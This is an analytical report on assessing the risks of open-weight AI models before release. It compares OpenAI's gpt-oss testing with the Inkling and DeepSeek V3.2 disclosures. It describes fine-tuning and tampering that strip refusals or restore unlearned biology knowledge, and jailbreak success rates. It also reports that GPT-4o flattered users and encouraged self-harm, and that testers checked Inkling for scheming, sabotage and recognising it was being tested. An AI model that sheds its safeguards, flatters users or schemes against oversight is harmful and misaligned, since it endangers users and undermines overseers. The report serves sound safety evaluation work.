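# Judging the risk of open-weight AI models before their licence, architecture and model card are published

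## What outsiders need to know before weights are published

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download. The weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that a model learns in training and then uses to turn an input into an output. Anyone who has them can run and change the model on their own machines, without the developer seeing or controlling what they do. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai in China have published models this way, as have Meta and OpenAI in the United States.

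There are good reasons to publish a model's weights. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence guided by more than 100 experts. Most researchers and small companies can therefore study or adapt such a model only if someone gives them the weights. Having the weights also lets users keep confidential data on their own premises. The survey put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones. With so small a gap, the worries about closed models, such as that they might help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, apply to open-weight models too, and the developer of an open-weight model cannot watch for misuse or cut off a user. Governments, security teams and companies that may want to host a model therefore have reason to judge it before its weights are published.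 How well they can do so depends on what the developer has published by then, which is often not much.

### The parts of a release and their usual order

Weights are useless without the architecture, the design of the network they belong to. The architecture covers the number of layers, the number of parameters (in practice, another word for weights), the attention method (how the model relates parts of a text to one another) and the context length (how much text the model can take in at once). Some models have a mixture-of-experts architecture, which uses only part of the parameters for each token (a word or piece of a word). The total parameter count largely determines how much memory such a model needs, while the smaller number of parameters active for each token largely determines how much computing that token takes. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*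 (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as open-weight only if the developer supplies the complete weights, the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens), a full account of the architecture and enough code to run the model.

The licence sets the terms on which people may use, change, host and share the weights. It can restrict who uses a model, for instance by age, and what they use it for. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) mentions clauses that forbid competing with the developer. Such restrictions are one reason an open-weight model may not be open source. Anyone who accepts the terms can download Meta's Llama models, but most specialists do not count them as open source because the terms are restrictive and the training code is not included.

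A model card is a document that a developer publishes with a model to describe its design, intended uses, test results and limits. Some cards are long technical reports with a section on safety, while others contain little more than scores on benchmarks (standard tests).

A release usually begins with an announcement. The developer or a partner then hosts the model on its servers, so people can use it without holding the weights. At this stage outsiders can do black-box testing, which means sending inputs and reading outputs. Next, the developer uploads the weights to a site such as Hugging Face, the largest platform for sharing models, along with the architecture, which people need to run the model. The licence and model card may arrive before, with or after the weights, and some developers never publish safety results. People then make modified copies. Many are harmless, such as versions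 compressed for smaller machines or adapted to a neglected language, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) also points to thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned (trained further on a small set of examples) specifically to disable the safeguards.

### Why nobody can take a release back

A developer can publish a closed model's weights at any time but cannot recall them afterwards. Casper and colleagues illustrate this with two OpenAI models. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, in April 2025, outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to an earlier version. OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model downloaded more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face.

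Platforms can delete a model from their pages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that this is a real obstacle for casual users, but a determined person needs only one surviving copy. Kapoor and colleagues add that people can pass weights from one machine to another even if the developer objects. In March 2023, the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model spread well beyond the researchers Meta had approved. Flaws are also hard to fix after release. A host can correct a closed model for everyone at once, but the developer of an open-weight model can only publish a better version and hope that people switch to it, and those who want the flaw will keep using the old one.

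Publishing a model's weights too early is a worse mistake than publishing them too late. A delay deprives users of some weeks of benefit, but a developer cannot undo a premature release while anyone still has a copy. This is a strong reason to test before publishing, but a much weaker reason never to publish, because many models would do little harm in anyone's hands.

### Risk compared with what already exists

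Most analysts judge a release by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to what existing models and tools already make possible. A model that recites alarming facts from an encyclopedia adds almost no risk. Kapoor and colleagues proposed a six-step procedure for assessing marginal risk. The analyst names the threat, including the attacker and their resources; describes how much of the harm happens without open models; describes existing defences; looks for evidence of what open models add; asks how easily defenders could adapt; and states the assumptions and uncertainties in the analysis. They checked seven published studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. Those six studies did not establish on their own that open models had made matters worse, though their findings may still be correct.

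They assessed two examples. They found a low marginal risk for the automated search for software vulnerabilities, because attackers had automated tools long before language models, and defenders could use language models too. They found a considerable marginal risk for sexual images of real people made without consent, because people could tune open image models to depict a particular person, run them on an ordinary laptop and get around any guardrails. Both assessments date from February 2024. The one on vulnerabilities relied on what models could do then, and would need to be redone for a 2026 model.

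A model's marginal risk depends heavily on the baseline. If analysts compare each new model with the best open-weight model already available, almost every release will look like a small step. Yet if each of ten releases makes some harm 3 percent more likely than the one before (an invented figure), the harm is 34 percent more likely after the tenth than at the start. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns of this kind of accumulation, and one sensible response is to keep a fixed baseline alongside the moving one. A comparison with closed models depends on how well their safeguards hold, and Kapoor and colleagues caution against assuming that they hold well. They also concede that marginal risk does not settle whether to publish, because the procedure for assessing it leaves out the benefits of release and cannot cover dangers that nobody has thought of.

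### The quantity that outsiders want to know

Whatever the baseline, the comparison needs an estimate of what the new model can do for someone who means harm, and that person can modify the model. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.ai, argue that assessors should consider the capability a well-resourced person could extract from the weights by further training, rather than the model as released. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) takes the same position, on the grounds that users can easily switch off external filters and can alter the model itself in any way they like.

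A little notation makes this precise. Let W be the weights and B a budget, which covers money, computing time, data and skill. Let s(W, p) be the score that the weights W reach on some dangerous task when given the prompt p. With the budget B a person can afford certain changes to the weights and certain prompts. Write m(W) for the weights after a change m. The quantity at issue is then

D(B) = the highest value of s(m(W), p) over all changes m and prompts p that together cost no more than B.

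Leaving the model unchanged counts as one of the possible changes and uses none of the budget. D(B) can only rise or stay level as the budget grows, so calling a model safe means little without specifying the budget.

Tse and colleagues distinguish four groups of people by their means. Ordinary users rely on published tricks and ready-made software. Skilled developers can do light retraining on a single machine, and professional teams can retrain a model in full. Well-resourced actors have money, data and expertise comparable to those of a model developer. Once a professional team has removed a model's safeguards and published the result, an ordinary user can download it. The user still needs hardware to run it, however, and this is expensive for the largest models, so Tse and colleagues expect the danger from those models to lie mainly with well-resourced actors. That reasoning depends on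 how much the models actually cost to run, and it weakens if somebody hosts the stripped copy for others.

### Why black-box tests set only a floor

A black-box tester tries some set of prompts on the unchanged model and records the best score. If the attacker could afford those same prompts, the following holds:

best score over the prompts tested ≤ best score over all affordable prompts ≤ D(B).

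The first step is true because the best result from some prompts can't exceed the best result from all prompts. The gap may be wide, since no tester can try more than a tiny fraction of them. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) note in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* that there are more possible 20-token strings than particles in the known universe. The second step is true because leaving the weights unchanged is one of the options, and adding other options can't lower the maximum.

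A high score on a dangerous task in a black-box test shows that a model is dangerous, but a low score doesn't show that it is safe. The model may be harmless, but it may also be dangerous if nobody prompted it in the right way or if a little retraining would remove its safeguards.

Results from hosted access are harder to interpret because the system on the server includes more than the weights. Michaelov and colleagues list what a provider may add without telling anyone: hidden instructions before the user's text, filters on the output, web search and other tools. A filter can make the weights look safer than they are. A search tool can make the bare model look more capable, so the score is a floor for what an attacker could do with the weights only if the attacker can attach a similar tool, which is often possible. The provider may also change the model without notice. Michaelov and colleagues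 cite a test of recognising prime numbers in which results for the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 differed by up to 60 percent. If a developer previews one version and publishes another, the preview score is not a floor for the published model. Outsiders have no sure way to rule this out until they can run the weights themselves.

A tampering test measures what a model can do after the tester has changed its weights or internal signals. The result is still a lower bound on D(B), because an attacker may find a better change than any the tester tried. But a tester who keeps the black-box results and adds tampering tests within the same budget can only raise that bound. Tse and colleagues go further and write that such tests give tighter upper bounds on what people could extract. This claim is too strong for D(B), because no finite series of attempts can establish an upper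 bound. It is more plausible for what clever prompts alone could achieve, and there is experimental evidence on that question.

### What Che and colleagues found

Che and colleagues applied eight published "unlearning" methods, which try to make a model forget a body of knowledge while keeping its other abilities, to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta. They targeted biology knowledge that could be used for harm as well as good. They saved each model at several points in the process and added one that another group had released, for a total of 65 models. They then tried to bring the knowledge back with five kinds of attack that use prompts and six that alter the model, and measured success with a multiple-choice test.

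The better of two retraining attacks did at least as well as the best prompt-based attack on 64 of the 65 models. The UK AI Security Institute also supplied a prompt-based attack that the team's other members had not seen, and retraining did at least as well as that attack on 60 of the 65.

The scores of individual models show how misleading a black-box test can be. The original model answered 70 percent of the biology questions correctly. After treatment with the method that best combined forgetting with general ability, it scored 26 percent, about the same as guessing. The best prompt-based attack raised the score only to 28 percent, so a tester with hosted access would have reported that the knowledge was gone. The best tampering attack raised it to 66 percent. Only one of the eight methods resisted retraining reasonably well, but the models it produced were poor at writing fluent text,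 so their resistance is of little use.

The results may not hold for larger models. All 65 came from one small model, and a multiple-choice biology test does not measure the ability to make a weapon. The attacks mostly recovered knowledge that the model had once held, whereas D(B) also includes abilities that someone might add with new data. On the original model, where nobody had suppressed anything, the best tampering attack reached 71 percent, below the 75 percent of the best prompt-based attack. Tampering seems to have an advantage when a developer has hidden an ability instead of leaving it out. This is the relevant case here, because safeguards in released models mostly hide abilities.

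Few developers report such tests. Casper and colleagues read the documentation of the ten most-downloaded families of open-weight language models from 2025 and found tampering tests in only one, OpenAI's gpt-oss. Six of the ten mentioned selecting training data for safety, and none mentioned training meant to make the safeguards hard to remove. Casper and colleagues caution that developers may have done things they did not document. They also note that the field has no standard procedure for these tests and that results can vary widely with the retraining settings, so outsiders need the details of a reported test before they can rely on it.

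### Which question needs which document

Capability is only part of what outsiders want to establish, and different items in a release bear on different questions.

| Question | Hosted access | Weights | Architecture | Licence | Model card |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What can it do? | A floor, for the system as served | Needed for tampering tests | Context length | May restrict testing | The developer's own results, if any |
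| Who can run it? | No answer | File size; a trial run | Needed: total and active parameters | Who has permission | Sometimes the hardware required |
| How durable are its safeguards? | Resistance to prompts only, mixed with the host's filters | Needed: only changed weights show it | Needed to load and retrain the weights | May forbid removal, cannot prevent it | How the developer built and tested them |
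| Who may host or test it? | The host's terms, for tests on its servers | No answer | No answer | Needed | Intended uses |
| Which legal duties apply? | Whether a service is on offer | Whether the public can download them | Parameter count, for estimating training compute | Needed where the law favours open models | Training compute and data, if stated |

The licence matters even though criminals will ignore it. A company that wants to host the model, or a laboratory that wants to test it, may have to wait until the terms are published. Even published terms can get in the way of testing. According to Casper and colleagues, some major open-weight developers offer testers no consistent protection from legal action, and some put up legal or technical obstacles to good-faith safety research. The licence can also change a developer's own obligations, since the European Union's AI Act exempts open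 models from part of its rules.

### What release settles and what it leaves open

Outsiders can fill many of the gaps in their knowledge on the day the weights are published. With little cooperation from the developer, they can read off the architecture, run a fixed version, separate the model from the filters around it, and see the probabilities it assigns to each possible next token, which hosted access often conceals. They can also start tampering tests. But testing takes days or weeks, copies spread in the meantime, and a bad result can no longer stop the release. A developer could publish the architecture and the licence in advance without giving anyone the ability to run the model.

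Training data is the most important of the things that stay unknown after release unless the developer discloses them. Nobody can read it off the weights, and without it outsiders cannot tell whether a model did well on a benchmark because it had already seen the questions, a problem that Kapoor and colleagues raise. The data also affects how long safeguards last. One study cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that removing harmful material before training hindered later misuse ten times more effectively than defences added afterwards. An outsider can test whether dangerous knowledge is hard to restore, but can only guess whether the developer filtered it out. Casper and colleagues complain that model cards often omit how much data a filter removed.

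Outsiders also need to know about the developer's own tests before the weights are published. The weights don't show whether the company tried to retrain its model for harmful purposes, or whether it found something worrying. Outsiders can run their own tests, but they can't learn from them what the company knew when it decided to publish, or which budget it had in mind when it judged the risk acceptable. After publication, nobody can see what people do with copies on private machines.

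A developer can give outsiders some of the information they need before it publishes the weights, while test results can still affect that decision. It can run tampering tests itself and publish the results, or give auditors full access to the weights under agreed conditions. It can also choose a staged release, widening access in steps and testing the model between them. In each case, the public still has to rely on what the developer or its auditors report.

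## How gpt-oss and Inkling were tested before their weights came out

Before publishing the weights of gpt-oss in 2025, OpenAI retrained the model to comply with harmful requests, to see what an attacker could get out of it. Thinking Machines, another American company, did the same with Inkling in 2026. Both companies concluded that their release would add little to the risk that open-weight models already posed. OpenAI supported this with a detailed study, but Thinking Machines published very few of its results, which makes its claim much harder to judge.

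### Why OpenAI delayed gpt-oss

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced on 31 March 2025 that the company would publish an open-weight reasoning model (one that works through a problem in writing before answering) within the year. According to ActuIA's *OpenAI delays launch of its open weight reasoning model again*, it would be OpenAI's first open-weight model since GPT-2 in 2019. OpenAI postponed the launch in June, citing an unexpected technical breakthrough, and again in mid-July, a week before the new date.

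When OpenAI delayed the model again, Altman said that the company needed to run more safety tests and review "high-risk areas", and that he did not know how long this would take. Both he and Aidan Clark, a research head at OpenAI, stressed that the company could not take the weights back once it had released them, according to BGR's *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again* and The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025).

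OpenAI published the model on 5 August in two sizes, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. It released the licence, architecture and safety results the same day, in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) and a separate study. During the delay, outsiders had known that a reasoning model was coming and that OpenAI was testing it, but Altman had not told them which risks worried the company or what result would stop the release.

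### How OpenAI searched for the worst case

OpenAI holds that tests of an open-weight model should cover the ways a malicious person could feasibly modify it, including by fine-tuning. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b, the larger gpt-oss model, in this way. They call the method malicious fine-tuning.

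The team that tested gpt-oss assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, good training software, relevant data and millions of dollars' worth of computing time, but who could not build a model of this quality from scratch. These resources are the budget B defined earlier, and the retrained model's scores are a lower bound on D(B). The bound is probably fairly high, because the team used OpenAI's own training software, which few attackers could match.

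The team first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, until it refused almost none of them, with no loss of general ability. They then trained it for dangerous work in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, it practised on specialist questions with access to a web browser. For cybersecurity, it practised on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the contestant breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to find a hidden piece of text. The team did not train it for a third danger that OpenAI tracks, AI speeding up its own development, because they thought the model was far from a worrying level in that area.

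To gauge absolute danger, Wallace and colleagues compared the retrained model with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below "High" capability. Under OpenAI's safety rules, the Preparedness Framework, a model reaches High in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. To gauge marginal risk, they compared the retrained model with three Chinese open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking.

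### What the retrained model could do

The team's four main biology tests gave these results for the retrained gpt-oss-120b:

| Test | Against human experts | Against o3 | Against the open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers on the stages of making a biological threat | Above the expert baseline of about 20% | Lower | Within the margin of error of all three |
| Tacit laboratory knowledge, multiple choice | Above the 80th-percentile expert (63%), below the experts' consensus answers (80%) | One point higher | About equal to Kimi K2 |
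| ProtocolQA: finding errors in published laboratory protocols | Below the baseline of 54% | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| TroubleshootingBench: finding errors in unpublished protocols | Below the 80th-percentile expert (36.4%) | Lower | Clearly above all three |

The released gpt-oss scored zero on the long answers because it refused to give them. After retraining, it did better than the experts. Testing only the released version would not have revealed this.

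The one-point lead over o3 on tacit knowledge means little, because o3 is ahead on that test in the model card. The results may differ because Wallace and colleagues tested a near-final version of gpt-oss, while the card covers the final one. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, ran four further tests. On average, the retrained model did about as well as o3 and scored 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a web browser.

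OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved several other biology datasets. It had not halved them for o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability, yet gpt-oss did about as well as o4-mini on biology once Wallace and colleagues had trained both to stop refusing. They infer that putting biology data back might not help an attacker much in the short term. The comparison is weak evidence about filtering in general, since a model can learn a good deal from half of a dataset. Wallace and colleagues also list restoring the filtered documents among the steps that might have raised the scores.

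The extra training barely improved the model's cybersecurity skills. Its score on professional-level puzzles rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and OpenAI puts it three percentage points below o3. The team also used five simulated networks in which a model must string together the steps of an attack, and no model completed one without hints. They tried several other ways to improve gpt-oss's performance, and none added more than four points. They estimate the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve three-quarters of them. A well-funded attacker could make that many attempts when searching published code for flaws, but doing so on a live system would probably attract attention.

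The model failed mostly because it managed its time badly, used its tools clumsily and gave up on promising approaches too soon, rather than because it lacked hacking skill. The team used only basic tools, and better software around the model might make up for some of these faults, so the cybersecurity result could go out of date faster than the biology one.

Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add a small amount of new biological capability without substantially advancing what open-weight models could do. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group found that even the retrained model did not reach High in either field. These results contributed to the decision to publish the weights.

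Wallace and colleagues probably overstated the retrained gpt-oss's lead over the three rival models, because they did not retrain the rivals and tested them without the browsing tool that gpt-oss had. That error is on the cautious side. But their training data was small and patchy. It included no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software, for instance, and an attacker with better data might get further. Most of the tests were also harmless stand-ins for the difficult steps of an attack, so they do not measure how much the model would help a real attacker.

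### What the outside reviewers saw and asked for

OpenAI asked three outside reviewers to comment on the method: the researcher Daniel Kang, SecureBio, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities. They received an early draft of the study, unpublished details of the training data and a one-hour session with its authors. The transcripts METR saw came from o4-mini, which OpenAI had put through malicious fine-tuning, so METR was judging the method from its results on that model rather than on gpt-oss.

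METR (2025) describes its remit as intentionally narrow. OpenAI would consider only recommendations that concerned catastrophic risk, improved the testing, and took no more than 14 business days to carry out. METR did not assess the model as a whole or the merits of publishing its weights. It worked under a non-disclosure agreement and had to submit its account to OpenAI for approval. OpenAI had METR remove a reference to differences between the draft and the published study, though METR says its conclusions stayed the same.

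The reviewers made 22 recommendations, 17 of them from METR. OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers had marked as most urgent. METR asked OpenAI to define the attacker's resources, to train the model harder on its weakest skill, and to separate failures caused by refusal from those caused by lack of ability. OpenAI did all of this at least in part. It also created TroubleshootingBench, whose protocols are not available online, so that a model could not score well by having seen the answers. It turned down a request to use the best of several attempts in every test because it expected little gain.

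The case relied heavily on ProtocolQA because, according to METR, o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on the other three of OpenAI's four biology tests. An earlier version of ProtocolQA had given inflated scores, so OpenAI had to correct it and rerun every model. One recommendation was to drop the test from the criteria for High because it covers real laboratory troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI refused, saying this would leave a major gap. TroubleshootingBench, a new test on which o3 also fell short of the experts, made the case less dependent on ProtocolQA.

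METR's most important request, to know what a model would have to score for OpenAI to call it High, went largely unmet. OpenAI first answered that it weighs all the evidence together. When METR asked again, OpenAI said it had set thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but it did not share them or explain the reasoning behind them. Outsiders can therefore see that gpt-oss fell short of human experts on two tests, but not how close it came to a result that would have made OpenAI withhold it.

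### How Thinking Machines decided to publish Inkling

Thinking Machines, Mira Murati's company, published the weights of Inkling, its first model, on 15 July 2026. Customers could fine-tune it from the same day on Tinker, the company's platform, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). The company also previewed a smaller model, Inkling-Small, but held back its weights until it had finished testing. It published them on 30 July.

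Thinking Machines explained its reasoning after both releases, in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*. Its policy is to assess whether the model is safe and whether the "ecosystem" is ready. Safety depends on what harmful tasks the model can complete, how accessible it is, and what happens once someone removes its guardrails. The ecosystem is ready if the people who would have to cope with misuse have had time to prepare. For instance, organisations need to patch their systems and catch attacks in progress, and researchers need to build defensive tools. At each step the company aims to choose the most open option that the evidence supports.

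The policy describes a staged release in which a company might first let selected defenders use a model on its servers, then let vetted people fine-tune it there, then open monitored access to everyone, and publish the weights only if evidence from the earlier stages supports doing so. Thinking Machines says it has not yet settled what evidence should justify each step or how to measure readiness, and it promises a fuller framework with conditions for stopping.

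Inkling went through little of this. Outside testers had early access, but the public got hosted fine-tuning and the weights on the same day, so the company could not learn from public use before making the release irreversible. Its only published remark on whether defenders are ready is that they already face models at or above Inkling's level. That may be a good reason to think Inkling changes little, but it doesn't show that defenders are coping.

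### What Inkling's testers looked for

Four outside organisations tested Inkling before its release. Scale AI tried to make it break the company's rules on general misuse. Handshake AI examined how it responds to vulnerable users, covering suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and child safety. FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Apollo Research looked for signs that the model might escape human control, such as scheming, sabotage, and recognising when it is being tested.

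Thinking Machines reports the testers' findings together in one sentence, without scores. The testers found no abilities that would meaningfully raise real-world risk beyond what existing open-weight models allow or, "where relevant", no safeguards meaningfully weaker than those of such models. The company does not say which testers reached which of these two quite different findings. It also does not say whether FAR.AI worked with a version of the model with its refusals removed, which matters because an attacker would use one.

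The company made such versions of both models itself and ran them on its own tests of dangerous knowledge and skills. It reports that they gave no new help with weapons or cyberattacks and remained comparable to existing open-weight models. It does not name the existing models in this context, give the scores or say how much computing the retraining took.

As described, Thinking Machines' test was narrower than OpenAI's. Thinking Machines trained its models to comply with harmful requests, while OpenAI also trained gpt-oss to be better at biology and hacking. The difference may not be large, since Wallace and colleagues attribute most of their model's improvement in biology to the browsing tool and the removal of refusals. Still, Thinking Machines' result is weak evidence of what an attacker could add with specialist data.

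The only safety scores in Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) come from two public benchmarks of how a model handles harmful requests. Inkling scored 98.6 percent on StrongREJECT. On FORTRESS, it scored 78.0 percent on adversarial prompts, the best result among the six open-weight models listed, and 95.9 percent on harmless prompts that check for excessive refusal. These scores measure refusals, which the company warns in its own policy against treating as a lasting safeguard in an open-weight model. The card gives no figures on what the model can do once its refusals have been removed.

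The card does say that Inkling sometimes goes along with harmful requests framed indirectly or as role-play. It advises businesses to add their own filters, but an attacker can leave these out. Reviewing the release the next day in *Inkling*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote that the card was much shorter than he had come to expect from American AI laboratories.

### What an outsider could have checked

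| | gpt-oss-120b | Inkling | Inkling-Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known before the weights | A reasoning model was coming, after more safety tests | Weights came with the launch | Total and active parameters; testing under way |
| Licence | Apache 2.0 with a usage policy | Apache 2.0 | Apache 2.0 |
| Layers | 36 | 66 | 42 |
| Parameters, total and active | 116.8 billion and 5.1 billion | 975 billion and 41 billion | 276 billion and 12 billion |
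| Memory needed, compressed version | One 80 GB processor | At least 600 GB | At least 180 GB |
| Published safety results | Refusals, and dangerous abilities before and after retraining | Refusals; conclusions on dangerous abilities | Refusals; conclusions on dangerous abilities |

The Apache 2.0 licence lets people use, change and pass on a model with few conditions. For all three models, the full model card came out at the same time as the weights, so nobody without early access could have checked the safety claims before the release.

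After the release, outsiders could check part of OpenAI's claim because they had the weights and a description of the method, and some of the tests draw on public material. OpenAI withheld the retrained weights with good reason, since publishing them would have given everyone a gpt-oss without refusals. It also withheld its training software and at least one set of biology questions. An outsider with enough money could show that OpenAI was wrong by training gpt-oss to a much higher score. A failed attempt would add some support for the claim without proving it.

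Outsiders could run the same kind of experiment on Inkling's weights and find out whether it is more dangerous than another open-weight model. But they couldn't tell whether Thinking Machines had tested it well, because they would have no reported scores to compare their results with.

For two weeks, people who wanted to judge Inkling-Small in advance had its size and the larger Inkling model to examine. Thinking Machines' *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) shows the smaller model beating Inkling on several tests, though people might reasonably have expected it to be weaker. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it scores 89.5 percent to Inkling's 87.2. It resists adversarial prompts less well, scoring 71.6 percent on FORTRESS to Inkling's 78.0.

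The same card gives some indirect support to the company's claim about marginal risk. DeepSeek V4 Flash, an open-weight model of almost the same size as Inkling-Small, has the same score of 40 on a general index of ability, so people could already download a model of that size and strength. But the index is only a rough guide to danger, and two models with the same score may differ in their knowledge of pathogens.

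### A baseline that keeps rising

OpenAI and Thinking Machines both relied on the argument that people could already download similar models. The problem with this argument, as described earlier, is that each release raises the baseline for the next. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel make this objection to gpt-oss in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* They describe OpenAI's approach as based on "a moving target", tied to the company's internal rules and free of external oversight. They add that within weeks DeepSeek and Alibaba published similarly capable models without presenting comparable tests. Their point about oversight needs some qualification, because outside reviewers did examine the method. But the reviewers had no power over the release, and METR's remit did not include judging whether the release was wise.

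New open-weight models came out while OpenAI was testing gpt-oss, which changed the baseline for comparison. At first, OpenAI compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, the strongest open-weight model that SecureBio had available. SecureBio found that the retrained gpt-oss generally did better than R1-0528, although problems with R1's browsing tool made the comparison uncertain. Moonshot AI and Alibaba then released Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, which OpenAI added to its own comparisons and found competitive with the retrained gpt-oss. The same model would have looked like a larger advance if OpenAI had published a few weeks earlier.

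By July 2026 the baseline had risen much further. In OpenAI's model card, o3 scored 83.3 percent on GPQA Diamond and gpt-oss-120b scored 80.1. Inkling scored 87.2, and Kimi K2.6, the best open-weight model in Inkling's card, scored 91.1. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, o3 scored 24.9 percent with tools, gpt-oss-120b 19.0 and Inkling 46.0. The companies ran these tests separately and with different tools, so small differences are not meaningful, but Inkling's lead over the two OpenAI models on Humanity's Last Exam is large.

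In 2025, OpenAI compared gpt-oss with o3, which was below its High capability threshold. Because gpt-oss mostly scored below o3, the comparison helped to show that releasing it was acceptable. Inkling scores higher than o3 on both of these general tests. If its biological skills have grown in proportion, the same comparison would not support releasing Inkling, although it still looks ordinary beside the open-weight models of 2026. General scores can't establish whether those skills have grown that much, but Thinking Machines could settle the question by publishing its biology results.

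Both developers accept part of the objection. Wallace and colleagues warn that small steps could add up to High capability, and they recommend assessing absolute risk as well as marginal risk. OpenAI assessed both, which is the best answer to the charge that it relied on a shifting baseline. Thinking Machines says that not advancing the frontier of dangerous capability is "important but not sufficient". It says it also considered whether Inkling's handling of images and sound, or the ease of adapting it, made harmful abilities easier to use. It expects to change its approach as its models approach the frontier.

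The developers can also fairly argue that, if equally capable models are already available, one company withholding its weights denies attackers very little and deprives ordinary users of a useful model. The objection is to the combined effect of such decisions, for which no single developer is accountable. OpenAI and Thinking Machines each chose their own baseline for comparing marginal risk. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, notes that such comparisons need shared baselines, which are often hard to establish.

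Keeping the same threshold from one release to the next would answer the objection better than any choice of rival models. METR would ideally like developers to publish defined thresholds and keep them the same for each new model. Where new tests make this difficult, it suggests a compromise in which developers update the thresholds regularly but show them to the public or outside reviewers before running the tests. OpenAI says it has fixed thresholds for biology and chemistry, so it could publish them without having to create new ones, but it would have to accept that outsiders could then see when a model had crossed them.

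## DeepSeek V3.2 and the releases that came without safety results

When DeepSeek published the weights of its V3.2 model in December 2025, it disclosed even less about safety than Thinking Machines later did with Inkling. Shakeel Hashim pointed out that week, in Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*, that the document describing the model did not mention any safety testing before release. Outsiders couldn't tell whether DeepSeek had tested V3.2 and withheld the results or had not tested it at all, and they are in the same position with hundreds of other Chinese models.

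### What DeepSeek published with V3.2

DeepSeek was open about V3.2's performance, claiming that the model competes with the best American ones, though it is slightly behind them. V3.2-Speciale, a version released the same month, did better still. According to Zhang, it beat OpenAI's GPT-5 on many well-known reasoning tests and matched Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro. It would also have won a gold medal at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students.

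Although outsiders could now test and retrain V3.2, they could not find out whether DeepSeek had done so before releasing it, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Nor could they find out what result, if any, would have made DeepSeek withhold the weights.

Hashim thought V3.2 was probably not capable enough to be dangerous. He had seen few concrete cases of people doing serious harm with DeepSeek's models, though there were reports of some cyberattacks. He objected that some future model will cross a dangerous threshold, possibly soon, and that its developer needs to notice before publishing the weights. A developer that skips the tests while its models are harmless may not notice when that changes.

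Hashim's reassurance about V3.2 is weaker than it looks. He also notes that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all warned that their models were close to being truly dangerous, above all by helping novices to make biological weapons. If V3.2 was only slightly behind those models, it was not far from that point either. It may still have been safe, since general ability is only a rough guide to danger, but finding out required biology tests, which only DeepSeek could run before it released the weights.

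Hashim also thought DeepSeek's silence would do political harm by raising doubts about whether China takes AI safety seriously, giving American companies an excuse to cut corners too, and strengthening the case for restricting China's access to advanced chips. If DeepSeek did test V3.2 and found nothing alarming, it caused this harm for no good reason.

### Why nobody could tell whether DeepSeek had tested

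Documentation without safety results could come from a company that ran no tests, one that ran them and found no problems, or one that found a problem and released the model anyway. The last case would matter most to the public, and it also gives a company the strongest motive to withhold the results.

There is some evidence that DeepSeek does test its models. According to Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026), the company says in a general document about training that it carries out safety evaluations and simulated attacks and is developing internal systems to manage risk. But this account of its general practice doesn't show whether V3.2 went through those tests, which dangers they covered or how the model performed.

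DeepSeek has also published an unflattering safety figure for an earlier model. Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?* cites a statistic from the company's technical papers: jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards, worked on DeepSeek's model up to three times as often as on comparable models from Alibaba, Anthropic and OpenAI. DeepSeek claimed to have solved the problem with a "risk control system". If that system runs on the company's servers, as seems likely, it does not protect downloaded copies. Still, the figure shows that DeepSeek knew how to run and report such a test well before V3.2.

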